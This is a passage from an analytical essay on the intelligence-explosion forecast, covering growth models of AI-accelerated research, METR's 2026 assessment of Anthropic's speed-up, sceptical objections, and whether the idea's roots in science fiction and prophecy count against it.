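where U is the rise in the researcher's output, g is the speed-up of an hour of coding, β is the share of work time that went to coding before AI, and σ measures how easily code can substitute for other work. The rise in code equals g^σ ÷ U^(σ−1), so setting that to 8 gives g. The rows below assume that coding used to take 30% of a researcher's time. At σ = 1, the formula becomes g^β.

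| σ | Speed-up of coding | Rise in researcher's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code is a poor substitute) | 36x | 1.78x |
| 1 | 8x | 1.87x |
| 2 (code is a good substitute) | 3.9x | 1.86x |

The researcher's gain hardly changes as the coding speed-up varies from 4x to 36x. It depends far more on the share of time that went to coding. If that share was half, the gain at σ = 1 would be 2.8x. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, so the gain from coding alone was probably smaller than in the table. Any help with planning or analysis would add to that gain.

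An earlier survey by METR (2026) found a similar gap between speed and value. Participants reported a median speed-up of 3x from AI, but said the value of their work had risen by only 1.4x to 2x. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard far faster than by hand, even though the project has little need for one.

Judgement about what to try is harder to measure, but the little evidence available suggests that models are weaker at it. When METR asked models in November to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. An AI could therefore write all of a company's code and perhaps double its researchers' output, but the company would still have to wait for people and experiments.

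### A model of self-accelerating research

Whether progress would speed up if AI took over all AI research depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. For example, if doing as much research again as has been done so far would double efficiency once, r is 1.

The rule for how long each doubling takes has a short derivation. To double efficiency, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But after a doubling, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. Dividing one by the other, each doubling takes

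2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. This is less than 1 whenever r is greater than 1. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling takes | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long as the last | 28.5 months | 148 months |
| 1 | The same time | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long as the last | 2.1 months | 38 months |

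Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.2, the growth model fits infinitely many doublings into 6 ÷ (1 − 0.89), or about 55 months, so it must stop applying by then. From the 17th doubling on, each would take less than a month, which is probably less time than developers need to train a new leading AI model.

At r = 0.8, progress continues but keeps slowing down. A value of r below 1 would therefore rule out a runaway process, but progress could still be very fast in the first years. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a calculation posted on the Alignment Forum in which r is 0.7 and computing power doesn't grow. The first year after full automation still brings as much progress as 3.5 years at the old rate. This is presumably because replacing a human staff with a much larger and faster AI staff speeds up research immediately, while diminishing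 returns take time to slow it down.

The model leaves out most of what could slow the loop, including competition between experiments for processors, minimum lengths for training runs and shortages of data. It treats r as constant, although r should fall as software approaches whatever limit physics and mathematics set. It also assumes that a thousand AI researchers working at once do a thousand times the work of one. But it leaves out some things that could speed up the loop too. More efficient software could make each AI researcher smarter as well as cheaper, and the supply of processors would probably keep growing.

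### How large r might be

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast research effort grew in a field with how fast the field's software improved. If effort doubled twice while efficiency doubled three times, r is 1.5. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used such evidence, including from computer vision, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and concluded that r could well be above 1. A model that Davidson and Thomas Houlden published the same year used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2.

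If the first doubling took six months, all the doublings would happen within about 15 months at the top of that range. At the bottom, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last. If every value in the range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, there is a 58% chance that r exceeds 1, which barely favours an explosion. The method may also overstate the return to researchers' effort alone, because companies bought far more computing power over the same years and some of the improvement may have come from running more experiments.

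Cunningham and colleagues state the condition more generally, with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. With fixed staff and computing power, progress in algorithms accelerates if

ε₁ + ε₂ × ε₃ > 1

where ε₁ is the effect of existing efficiency on the pace of further improvements, ε₂ is the effect of AI capability on that pace, and ε₃ is the effect of efficiency on capability. If ideas get harder to find, ε₁ is small. Suppose it is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency makes models 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 1%. The total is 0.4 + 0.5, or 0.9, and progress slows. If the same gain in capability speeds up research by 1.5%, the total is 1.15 and progress accelerates. In the simpler model, ε₁ equals 1 − 1/r and the rest of the loop adds 1, so the total exceeds 1 exactly when r does.

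The economists roughly estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Engineers' reports suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so the economists conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 9% per point multiplies productivity by 3.3 in a year, while 15% would multiply it by 7.1.

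The 9% comes from engineers' own reports, and people tend to overstate such gains, so the true figure may be lower. But the economists see ample evidence that it has been rising. Anthropic's staff reported being about twice as productive with a newer internal model as with Claude Mythos 5. That doubling would meet the 15% threshold if it were real and the newer model was no more than five ECI points ahead, but the doubling comes from the informal polls that METR distrusts.

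An acceleration might also be mostly limited to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish skill at improving AI algorithms from the broader skills that most jobs require, which may depend less on efficient algorithms. AI could then keep improving on AI research benchmarks without a comparable change in medicine or law. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models the whole economy. In a simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, growth becomes explosive within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough, but that is far from certain.

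In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine describe their calibration as very loose and a first draft. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including a shortage of data and skills that don't transfer. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that growth which keeps accelerating through many doublings is so unusual that predicting it requires strong evidence, which Good, Chalmers and later writers haven't supplied. One reason he gives for doubt is that ideas get harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

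However, r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, and this example doesn't favour Thorstad. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 20 times, so r was around 5. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the American economy as a whole supports him better, because it implies an r of roughly 0.3. AI software has so far improved much faster than the economy, but nobody knows whether that would last through another ten doublings.

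Thorstad also points out that huge increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in fields such as chess, where each doubling of hardware adds a roughly fixed number of rating points. Whether that progress counts as slow depends on how it is measured. On the usual chess rating scale, each extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.8, so when the rating rises steadily, the odds grow exponentially. Applying either description to AI research requires knowing how much faster a somewhat more intelligent researcher finds a better algorithm, and that is the point in dispute.

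Limited computing power is probably the most serious practical obstacle to an intelligence explosion. If every useful experiment needs a fixed amount of computing power, a million extra AI researchers would spend their time waiting for processors. They might get round this by running smaller experiments, choosing them better or finding faults before a run starts. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to test whether researchers could substitute for computing power. In one version of their model they largely could, but in another, which accounted for how large leading-edge experiments have become, they could not. The historical data therefore fit either answer.

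*Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential, because adding agents and computing power also adds repetition and loss. In the growth model, if twice as many agents do only √2 times as much useful research, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2. That would rule out acceleration for most of Davidson and Houlden's range. But human researchers also duplicate one another's work, so any r based on past growth in staff already includes much of this loss, and applying the full correction would count that part twice.

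In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish new AI methods from the products that use them and from the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity, because organisations have to change how they work and mistakes in hospitals or power stations are too dangerous for fast trial and error. In their view, these limits come from the outside world, and better software can't remove them.

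Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is persuasive about most of the economy but less so about AI companies. Those companies use new models internally before selling them, their research produces results on a computer, and a failed experiment usually costs only money. Slow procurement by hospitals doesn't prevent a fast loop of AI improving AI inside one laboratory. The argument is therefore mainly a reason to expect a delay between rapid AI research and its effects elsewhere. Slow adoption would slow the loop itself only if better AI required knowledge that people can get only in the field, or revenue that depends on wide adoption.

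### What the companies measure

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, tracks how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, although Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The index does not measure speed. If Claude's 26% had taken no time at all and the rest had gone at the old pace, the company would have been 1.35 times as fast.

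Anthropic's direct estimates of how much AI was speeding up its research rose through the year. In its August risk report, the company found that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). It had become less sure of this because its models were close to the maximum score on the most concrete tests. In September it still found no sustained doubling of its pace. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, put the speed-up at 1.5x or more, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

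METR has twice found Anthropic's account too reassuring. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report didn't adequately support its claims about automated research, partly because those claims relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also said that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling therefore deserves less weight than a neutral measurement would.

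The evidence from OpenAI is weaker. Its researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their agents, and their answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3x. Its models have gained ECI points only about 1.17 times as fast as the leading models had before. Naam sees no sign of an explosion in OpenAI's results on real research tasks, because the length of the tasks that agents could reliably complete grew slowly between June and October. But the success rate on tasks of four to eight hours had more than doubled since March, so his conclusion depends partly on the starting date.

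On 28 September, more than 20 researchers published a joint paper on automated AI research. They included the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so interest in the subject now extends well beyond a few enthusiasts. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper reports that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. However, extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't measure whether research is speeding itself up.

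AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which people invented and which use more computation on each answer. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that Claude Mythos Preview's unusually high scores might reflect Anthropic catching up with its rivals or making an unusually large increase in training. The model reportedly cost about five times as much, an increase that a company can't repeat every few months. Todd doubted that Anthropic's researchers had become three times as fast.

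### How METR reached its estimate for Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, addresses these rival explanations with far better data than outsiders had before. METR staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and algorithmic efficiency, figures on staffing and code, and spending on AI agents.

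METR found that Anthropic's models gained points on the company's own version of the ECI 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including unreleased models raised the estimate, which was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card, according to thezvi.

METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration. It is confident that training computing power didn't start growing faster, which rules out one of Todd's explanations for the period as a whole. Interviews and staff surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace, so METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR has not published a calculation behind the 80% figure. Staff described AI mostly as an assistant that makes people faster. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the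 most important parts of training by itself, although researchers had seen early signs that it might.

METR's estimate of 1.9 depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR for the drop. The index may have understated how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

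If the earlier models were better than their scores suggested, part of the measured acceleration isn't real. For example, if Anthropic's true pace before October 2025 was 36% higher than METR measured, the same recent progress would be only 1.4 times as fast as that earlier pace. The index also relies on tasks with checkable answers, where AI training works best, and METR is unsure how far the result applies to messier work.

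METR saw no sign that data, computing power or a lack of new algorithms would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This finding bears directly on the strongest objections, but METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the details, along with most of the key evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes could give other companies a roadmap. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a separate analysis from Anthropic.

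METR had some protection against bias, since it took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The result is also less suspect than if the team had set out to find a doubling. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

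AI is therefore probably already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, by anywhere from a modest amount to more than double. That is still some way from an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues count an acceleration as self-sustaining only if it continues with human labour and computing power held fixed. Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout, and METR ruled out only that training power grew faster than before. One would also expect a single jump to twice the old pace if AI gave research a large push and r were below 1.

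Later measurements could distinguish between the two. If Anthropic's models are still improving at about 1.9 times the old rate at the end of 2027, the push will have been a one-off. If the rate has reached three or four times the old one with no faster growth in staff or computing power, a one-off push would not explain it well. Even that wouldn't settle the value of r, since progress can keep accelerating for a while simply because AI is taking over more of the work. The growth model applies in full only once AI does all of it.

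## Whether its place in science fiction counts against the forecast

Thorstad and other critics question particular premises of the intelligence-explosion argument. Many people instead say "that's science fiction", which can stand for several separate arguments, some much better than others. They may mean that novelists made the idea up, that films have distorted people's sense of what is likely, that the belief is a religion in technical language, or that no observation could ever prove it wrong. Some also point out that even novelists who write about the singularity don't expect one.

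### An idea from novels

The singularity's place in science fiction doesn't make the forecast false, because ideas from fiction can come true. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel of 1914, and the United States dropped two of them 31 years later. The singularity also comes only partly from fiction. Machines build better machines in John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932), three decades before Good's paper, but Good gave an argument for the idea, and Vinge defended it at a research symposium.

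Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to judge a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. An origin matters, though, when it is someone's only reason. If a person expects an intelligence explosion only because one happens in *Accelerando*, pointing this out removes their reason. Their probability should go back to what it was before they read the book, which need not be near zero.

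Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose someone thinks the event has a 20% chance of happening. Suppose also that novelists had a 90% chance of writing about it if it will happen, and an 80% chance if it won't, because they like dramatic ideas either way. Then

P(event, given the novels) = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 22%

The novels raise the estimate very slightly. For them to cut it from 20% to 10%, novelists would have to be less than half as likely to write about the event if it will happen as if it won't. It is hard to see why they would so strongly avoid ideas that turn out to be true.

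A better argument from fiction is that its inventions seldom come true. In Locus' *Charles Stross* (2011), Stross, who wrote *Accelerando*, listed AI among the genre's stock devices, along with faster-than-light travel, time travel and alien contact. He considered all of them plausible to some degree but thought they might never exist. If one such device in 20 becomes real, someone who knew only that AI was on the list should give it a 5% chance. To reach even odds, they would need evidence that is 19 times as likely if AI is possible as if it isn't.

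Every human brain is a working example of intelligence made from ordinary matter, and AI systems have beaten the best contest programmers. Both facts are evidence that very capable machines are possible, whereas faster-than-light travel, another science-fiction idea, conflicts with known physics. However, there is no working example of an intelligence explosion.

Novelists do not claim to be forecasting, either. Stross wrote in *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction They...* that authors like him are trying to earn a living and that any foresight is coincidental. Cory Doctorow, in an essay reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation, says his singularity stories are to futurism what romance novels are to love. Their novels are therefore poor evidence for or against a singularity.

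Fiction may also help to cause what it describes. In a talk quoted by Willison (2023), Stross complained that rich technologists had read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". Boucher and McAvan (2026) report wide agreement with this view. Moore's law is a loose precedent, because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent huge sums to keep to it. If investors fund AI partly because of novels they read as teenagers, the novels make a serious attempt to build such machines more likely, though the attempt would still fail if the machines are impossible.

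### What stories do to judgement

Fiction can also mislead people who don't believe any of it. Yudkowsky reports in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. His main objection is that stories don't contain probabilities. A novelist has to pick one possibility even where a forecaster could say "I don't know". He illustrates this with a scene in which the hero's weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20%, and a black disc from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%.

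People then reason from the novelist's choice as if it were a historical case. They point out, for example, that a very smart AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. Yudkowsky once caught himself reasoning this way. Somebody cited a character in *Marooned in Realtime* as a sign that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

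He describes the leap in bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds of a claim, so ten bits multiply the odds by about a thousand. In his illustration, a future as specific as the one in *The Matrix* needs 100 bits, and anyone who begins by asking whether it will happen has skipped the first 98. The numbers are invented, but he is right that most of the work in forecasting goes into finding which possibilities deserve attention, and a film supplies one without any of that work.

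Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), calls a related problem good-story bias. People whose sense of what is realistic comes from films and novels will overestimate how likely the outcomes that make good stories are. Few films show humanity suddenly dying out with nothing to replace it, because that wouldn't be much fun to watch. Bostrom thinks such an ending may still be far more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots. He suggests giving more weight to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones.

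Bostrom thought this correction might raise the estimated total risk of human extinction, even if it makes a singularity seem less likely, because people underrate the dull ways extinction could happen. Readers can also miss an extinction in a novel. Posting as cstross in May 2026, Stross said that humanity is extinct by the end of *Accelerando* and survives only as simulations or memories, but the book follows the same family throughout.

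Good-story bias is a reason to discount the parts of singularity stories that add excitement, such as a takeover that lasts a few hours or a machine that wants revenge. It is little reason to doubt that machines will outperform the best programmers, because a system that fixes bugs faster than any engineer would not make an exciting story.

### Long chains of likely steps

Detail creates a separate problem, because a scenario can't be more probable than any one of its steps and is usually much less probable. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

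People tend to judge a scenario more likely when it has more detail, even though adding detail can't raise its probability. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the probability of a complete break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another estimated the probability of both such a break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher estimates because the invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story more convincing.

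This applies to *AI 2027*, which specifies dozens of details. But the 35% is the chance of the exact ten-step story, and the outcome might be much more likely. Earlier steps may make later ones more likely. If the first has a 90% chance and each later one has a 98% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 75%. Some steps may also be unnecessary. In the scenario, China steals the leading company's model, but AI could take over research without any theft. If an outcome could come about in three independent ways, each with a 35% chance, the chance of at least one is 73%.

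Multiplying probabilities this way can make almost anything look unlikely. Somebody who divides a process into 20 steps and gives each a 90% chance gets a total of 12%, even if most of the steps would follow from the first few. Nielsen also assigns probabilities to the steps of the argument in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, but he uses only a few steps. He considers any probability from 10% to 90% reasonable for the step in which people build human-level AI. A figure of 1% would require an understanding of human thought that he doesn't believe anyone has.

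Lifland defended the detail in *AI 2027* by telling AXRP that a vague statement is more likely to be true, but a specific one gives people something to disagree with and build on. He and his co-authors also learned from trying to write an ending in which people had a long time to make AI safe, because they couldn't find international politics that made it believable. In the happier ending they published, a delay of a few months is enough, which they considered lucky.

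Another of Lifland's reasons is less reassuring. He said that a scenario feels more pressing or real than an abstract argument, which is the effect Yudkowsky warned about. Readers who come away more worried may have learned nothing new about the probability.

*AI 2027* has two endings, partly so that readers wouldn't think its authors more certain than they were. Schroeder (2011), in *I am the very model of a Singularitarian*, explains that people who use scenarios for planning usually write four, one for each combination of two uncertainties with two outcomes each, so that nobody mistakes one future for the default. Both endings of *AI 2027* follow from the same intelligence explosion, and they differ mainly in whether the American AI systems end up sharing people's aims. Neither shows AI doubling the pace of research and then levelling off, though that possibility is central to the dispute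 over METR's findings.

### The shape of a prophecy

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argues in detail that belief in the singularity resembles religious prophecy. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identifies features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in popular books about robots and AI. His article *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) takes most of its examples from Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

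| Feature | Early apocalyptic texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the world | Evil makes good people suffer | Minds learn slowly and die with their bodies |
| What will end it | God's plan, soon | The evolution of technology, soon |
| The world to come | A purified kingdom | A virtual world with superhuman machines |
| What people become | Glorified, angelic bodies | Immortal minds copied into machines |

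The resemblance to religion is real, and some of these authors acknowledge it. Kurzweil has written about the need for a new religion. Others have extended the comparison to the people who now run AI companies. Stross told AFP that the beliefs behind the race to build human-level AI are what technology-minded former Christians get when they "reinvent religion". Schwarz's *Conjuring the End* (2025) describes a narrative of doom and renewal among the technology elite.

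It is less clear what follows from the resemblance. In 2010 Geraci argued that these ideas influence funding and public debate whether or not they are plausible, which leaves open whether they are true. In *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), he goes further and argues that the parallels call the predictions into question, because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He grants that a graph of measured progress is more promising evidence than a vision in the night, but doubts that exponential growth can last.

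A long record of failed prophecies is a good reason to distrust someone who offers only a vision. It has much less bearing on a forecast based on measured progress in coding, which is entirely different evidence from what the prophets had. The record is also biased for predictions of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record one that came true, so it can contain only failures. Bostrom makes the same point about humanity's past survival, which anyone alive to look back would see no matter how dangerous the past had been.

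Geraci also wrote in 2018 that Moravec's vision seemed little closer than it had in the 1980s. He thought the gap between software that suggests email replies and godlike machines was larger than supporters of the vision admitted. Since then, machines have come much closer to being able to do intellectual work, but there has been no comparable progress towards copying a mind into a computer.

The most religious features in the table are mostly about copying minds. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot asks in *Software Immortals* (2012) whether the promise of living on as software is science or faith. That promise depends on patternism, the view that a mind is a pattern that could continue in a machine. A standard problem with patternism is that a computer could run two copies of a person, and they can't both be the original. Good's argument doesn't need patternism, since a machine could design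 better machines even if nobody escaped death. Moravec himself wrote that superintelligence "is not perfection".

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, make the stronger charge that belief in the singularity is fideistic, meaning held on faith alone, because they find neither rational arguments nor empirical evidence for it. If they were right about the evidence, that would be a sufficient objection, and the comparison with religion would add nothing. There is now some evidence, including METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in pace. That evidence may be weak, but accepting weak evidence is different from believing on faith.

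Stross followed his essay against the singularity with one tracing such ideas to Nikolai Fyodorov, a 19th-century Russian Orthodox librarian. In the forum thread *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, a reader called this guilt by association. The reader noted that Pythagoras was a vegetarian and asked whether all geometers must therefore be vegetarians. Another participant replied that Fyodorov matters only if people today share one of his mistaken beliefs.

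Webworm's *Silicon Valley Has a God Problem* refers readers to rebuttals of superintelligence published elsewhere, then discusses where the belief comes from. The belief's origins can't establish that it is mistaken, but if those rebuttals succeed, the origins help explain why intelligent people made the mistake.

Motives do matter when the evidence is somebody's word. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a company's head would say superhuman AI is near if it were true, and a 70% chance if it weren't, because the statement attracts investors either way. A listener who thought the claim 20% likely should then raise that only to about 25%. If the chances for an engineer with nothing to gain were 80% and 20%, the engineer's statement should raise the same listener's estimate to 50%. A believer who would say it whether or not it were true provides no evidence.

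Motives therefore deserve little attention where outsiders can check a result, as at the AtCoder finals, but a lot where they can't, as with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. A wish for immortality could also bias forecasters toward dates just before their own expected deaths, but Armstrong and Sotala did not find predictions clustered there.

### Claims that nobody can test

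Some versions of the singularity are open to the objection that they are compatible with every possible observation and so give no information about what will happen. Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) maintains that asking whether Kurzweil's idea is true misunderstands the nature of prophecy. It values the idea for revealing what its admirers think about human beings, and nothing that happens in 2045 could refute the idea when it is read that way.

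Claims that use the word "singularity" loosely are also hard to check. According to an article excerpted in oook.info's *August 2026 AI links* (2026), Altman said on a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Nobody can check this without knowing which of the word's many meanings he intended. The claim that machines will some day design their own successors is a little better, because events could confirm it, but it sets no deadline, so a failure to happen by any given date wouldn't count against it.

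Other versions include dates, so events can prove them wrong, as they already have with Good's. Vinge's period ends in 2030, and the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 will be tested sooner.

A single miss can't refute a forecast that gives a probability below 100%, but it can still count against the forecaster. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose one person gives a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 and another gives 10%. They score 0.16 and 0.81 if it arrives by then, and 0.36 and 0.01 if it doesn't. The worse forecaster may get the better score on a single event by luck, so the scores become informative only over many forecasts.

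### The novelist's case against

Stross's essay *Three arguments against the singularity* (June 2011) attracted attention because of its author. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) introduced him as someone who had written a lot of science fiction about the subject. If a novelist's belief in the singularity doesn't count as evidence, a novelist's disbelief shouldn't count for much either, so the essay has to be judged on its arguments.

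Stross discusses superintelligent AI, mind uploading, and the idea that people already live in a simulation, but only the first bears directly on an intelligence explosion. He argues that superintelligence would first require human-equivalent AI, which is unlikely because nobody would want to build it. Human intelligence evolved to help primates survive, and it comes with laziness, unstable moods and independent motives. Buyers want a car that drives without arguing about the destination. Conscious machines might also have rights, which could lead societies to restrict experiments on them. He therefore expects machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain", which would respond to people's needs.

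Much of this was perceptive for 2011. Stross wrote that people wanted computers that could take hints instead of needing every instruction spelled out, and many people now use language models for that reason. But his argument is about machines that resemble people, and Good's machine need not resemble a person. AI companies have an obvious reason to want a machine that designs better machines, and such a machine could be as obedient as Stross's car.

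Hanson made a similar objection in *Stross on Singularity*, on Overcoming Bias. He argued that knowing AI will differ from people in many ways is little help in predicting when it will appear, how fast it will improve, or how fast the economy will then grow. Hanson is hardly a partisan, since Stross had linked to one of his posts doubting that self-improving AI would lead to a singularity. Stross also claimed less than his title suggests. He says in the essay that he can't prove a singularity won't happen, and concludes only that it is unwise to live as if one were coming in his lifetime. He later told readers that he was mainly tired of the idea's fans.

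In *Charles Stross*, a LessWrong thread about the essay, one reader said that they sometimes moved towards a claim after seeing a smart opponent argue weakly against it. That can be reasonable, but only if the opponent has tried to make the best available case. A short essay by an exasperated novelist does not represent the objections well, and Thorstad's arguments about diminishing returns are much harder to answer.

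### The same tests for sceptics

Sceptics also rely on stories, such as the one in which inventors boast, investors lose their money, and the people who stayed calm turn out to be right. Because this story has a satisfying moral, readers should suspect good-story bias. Simon's 1965 prediction fits it well, but the cautious answers in Michie's survey don't.

Another popular story is that machines always turn out to need people. Dębiak's win over OpenAI's model in 2025 fitted that story, but a year later OpenAI's system won both divisions. Defenders of the story can also redefine programming as whatever part of the work people still do, in which case machines can never take it over.

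In *Cognitive biases*, Yudkowsky writes that people treat the hazards they have experienced as an upper limit. For example, communities that have prevented frequent small floods build on the flood plain, and when a big flood comes, it causes so much damage that the average yearly loss goes up. Programmers have kept their jobs through compilers and program generators, but that record doesn't set an upper limit on what a different kind of tool could do.

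Sceptics can also be wrong about mechanisms. Naam writes near-future novels and analyses AI data. In his older essay *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he argued that a singularity wasn't coming soon because hardly anyone had a reason to work on strong AI. Several of the world's most valuable companies now compete to build it. His recent scepticism has a better basis, since he measures the length of tasks that AI agents can reliably complete at real companies. If that length starts doubling every few months, his own data will be evidence against his view.

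### Telling a forecast from a trope

These objections suggest a practical test for both optimists and sceptics. Forecasters should define an event, give a date and a probability for it, and explain how it would come about. They should also be able to say what evidence would lower their estimate, and should have changed it in the past when the evidence changed.

| Claim | Event and date | Probability | Mechanism | Evidence that would lower it | Revisions |
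|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | More likely than not | AI speeds up AI research | The speed-up stops growing | Once later, three times earlier |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, 2005 to 2030 | None | Mostly faster hardware | People can't write software that uses the hardware | Reviewed in 2003 and kept |
| Stross, 2011 | No singularity in his lifetime | None | Nobody wants machines with motives of their own | Not stated | Admitted doubt, gave no new estimate |
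| "Machines will always need programmers" | No date | None | Rarely given | None | The meaning of "programmer" changes |

Forecasters can change a date in response to evidence or to avoid admitting they were wrong. A forecaster who moves the date only when the old one is about to pass, and always by the same number of years, is probably avoiding the admission. The AI Futures Project's revisions don't fit that pattern.

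A claim that fails the test may still be true. People may always need to program, for example, but the claim that they will gives nobody a way to find out in time to act on it. Passing the test doesn't make a forecast correct either. Von Foerster's population curve had a defined event, an exact date and decades of data that could count against it, and lacked little except a probability. When the date came, on 13 November 2026, a little over eight billion people were alive.
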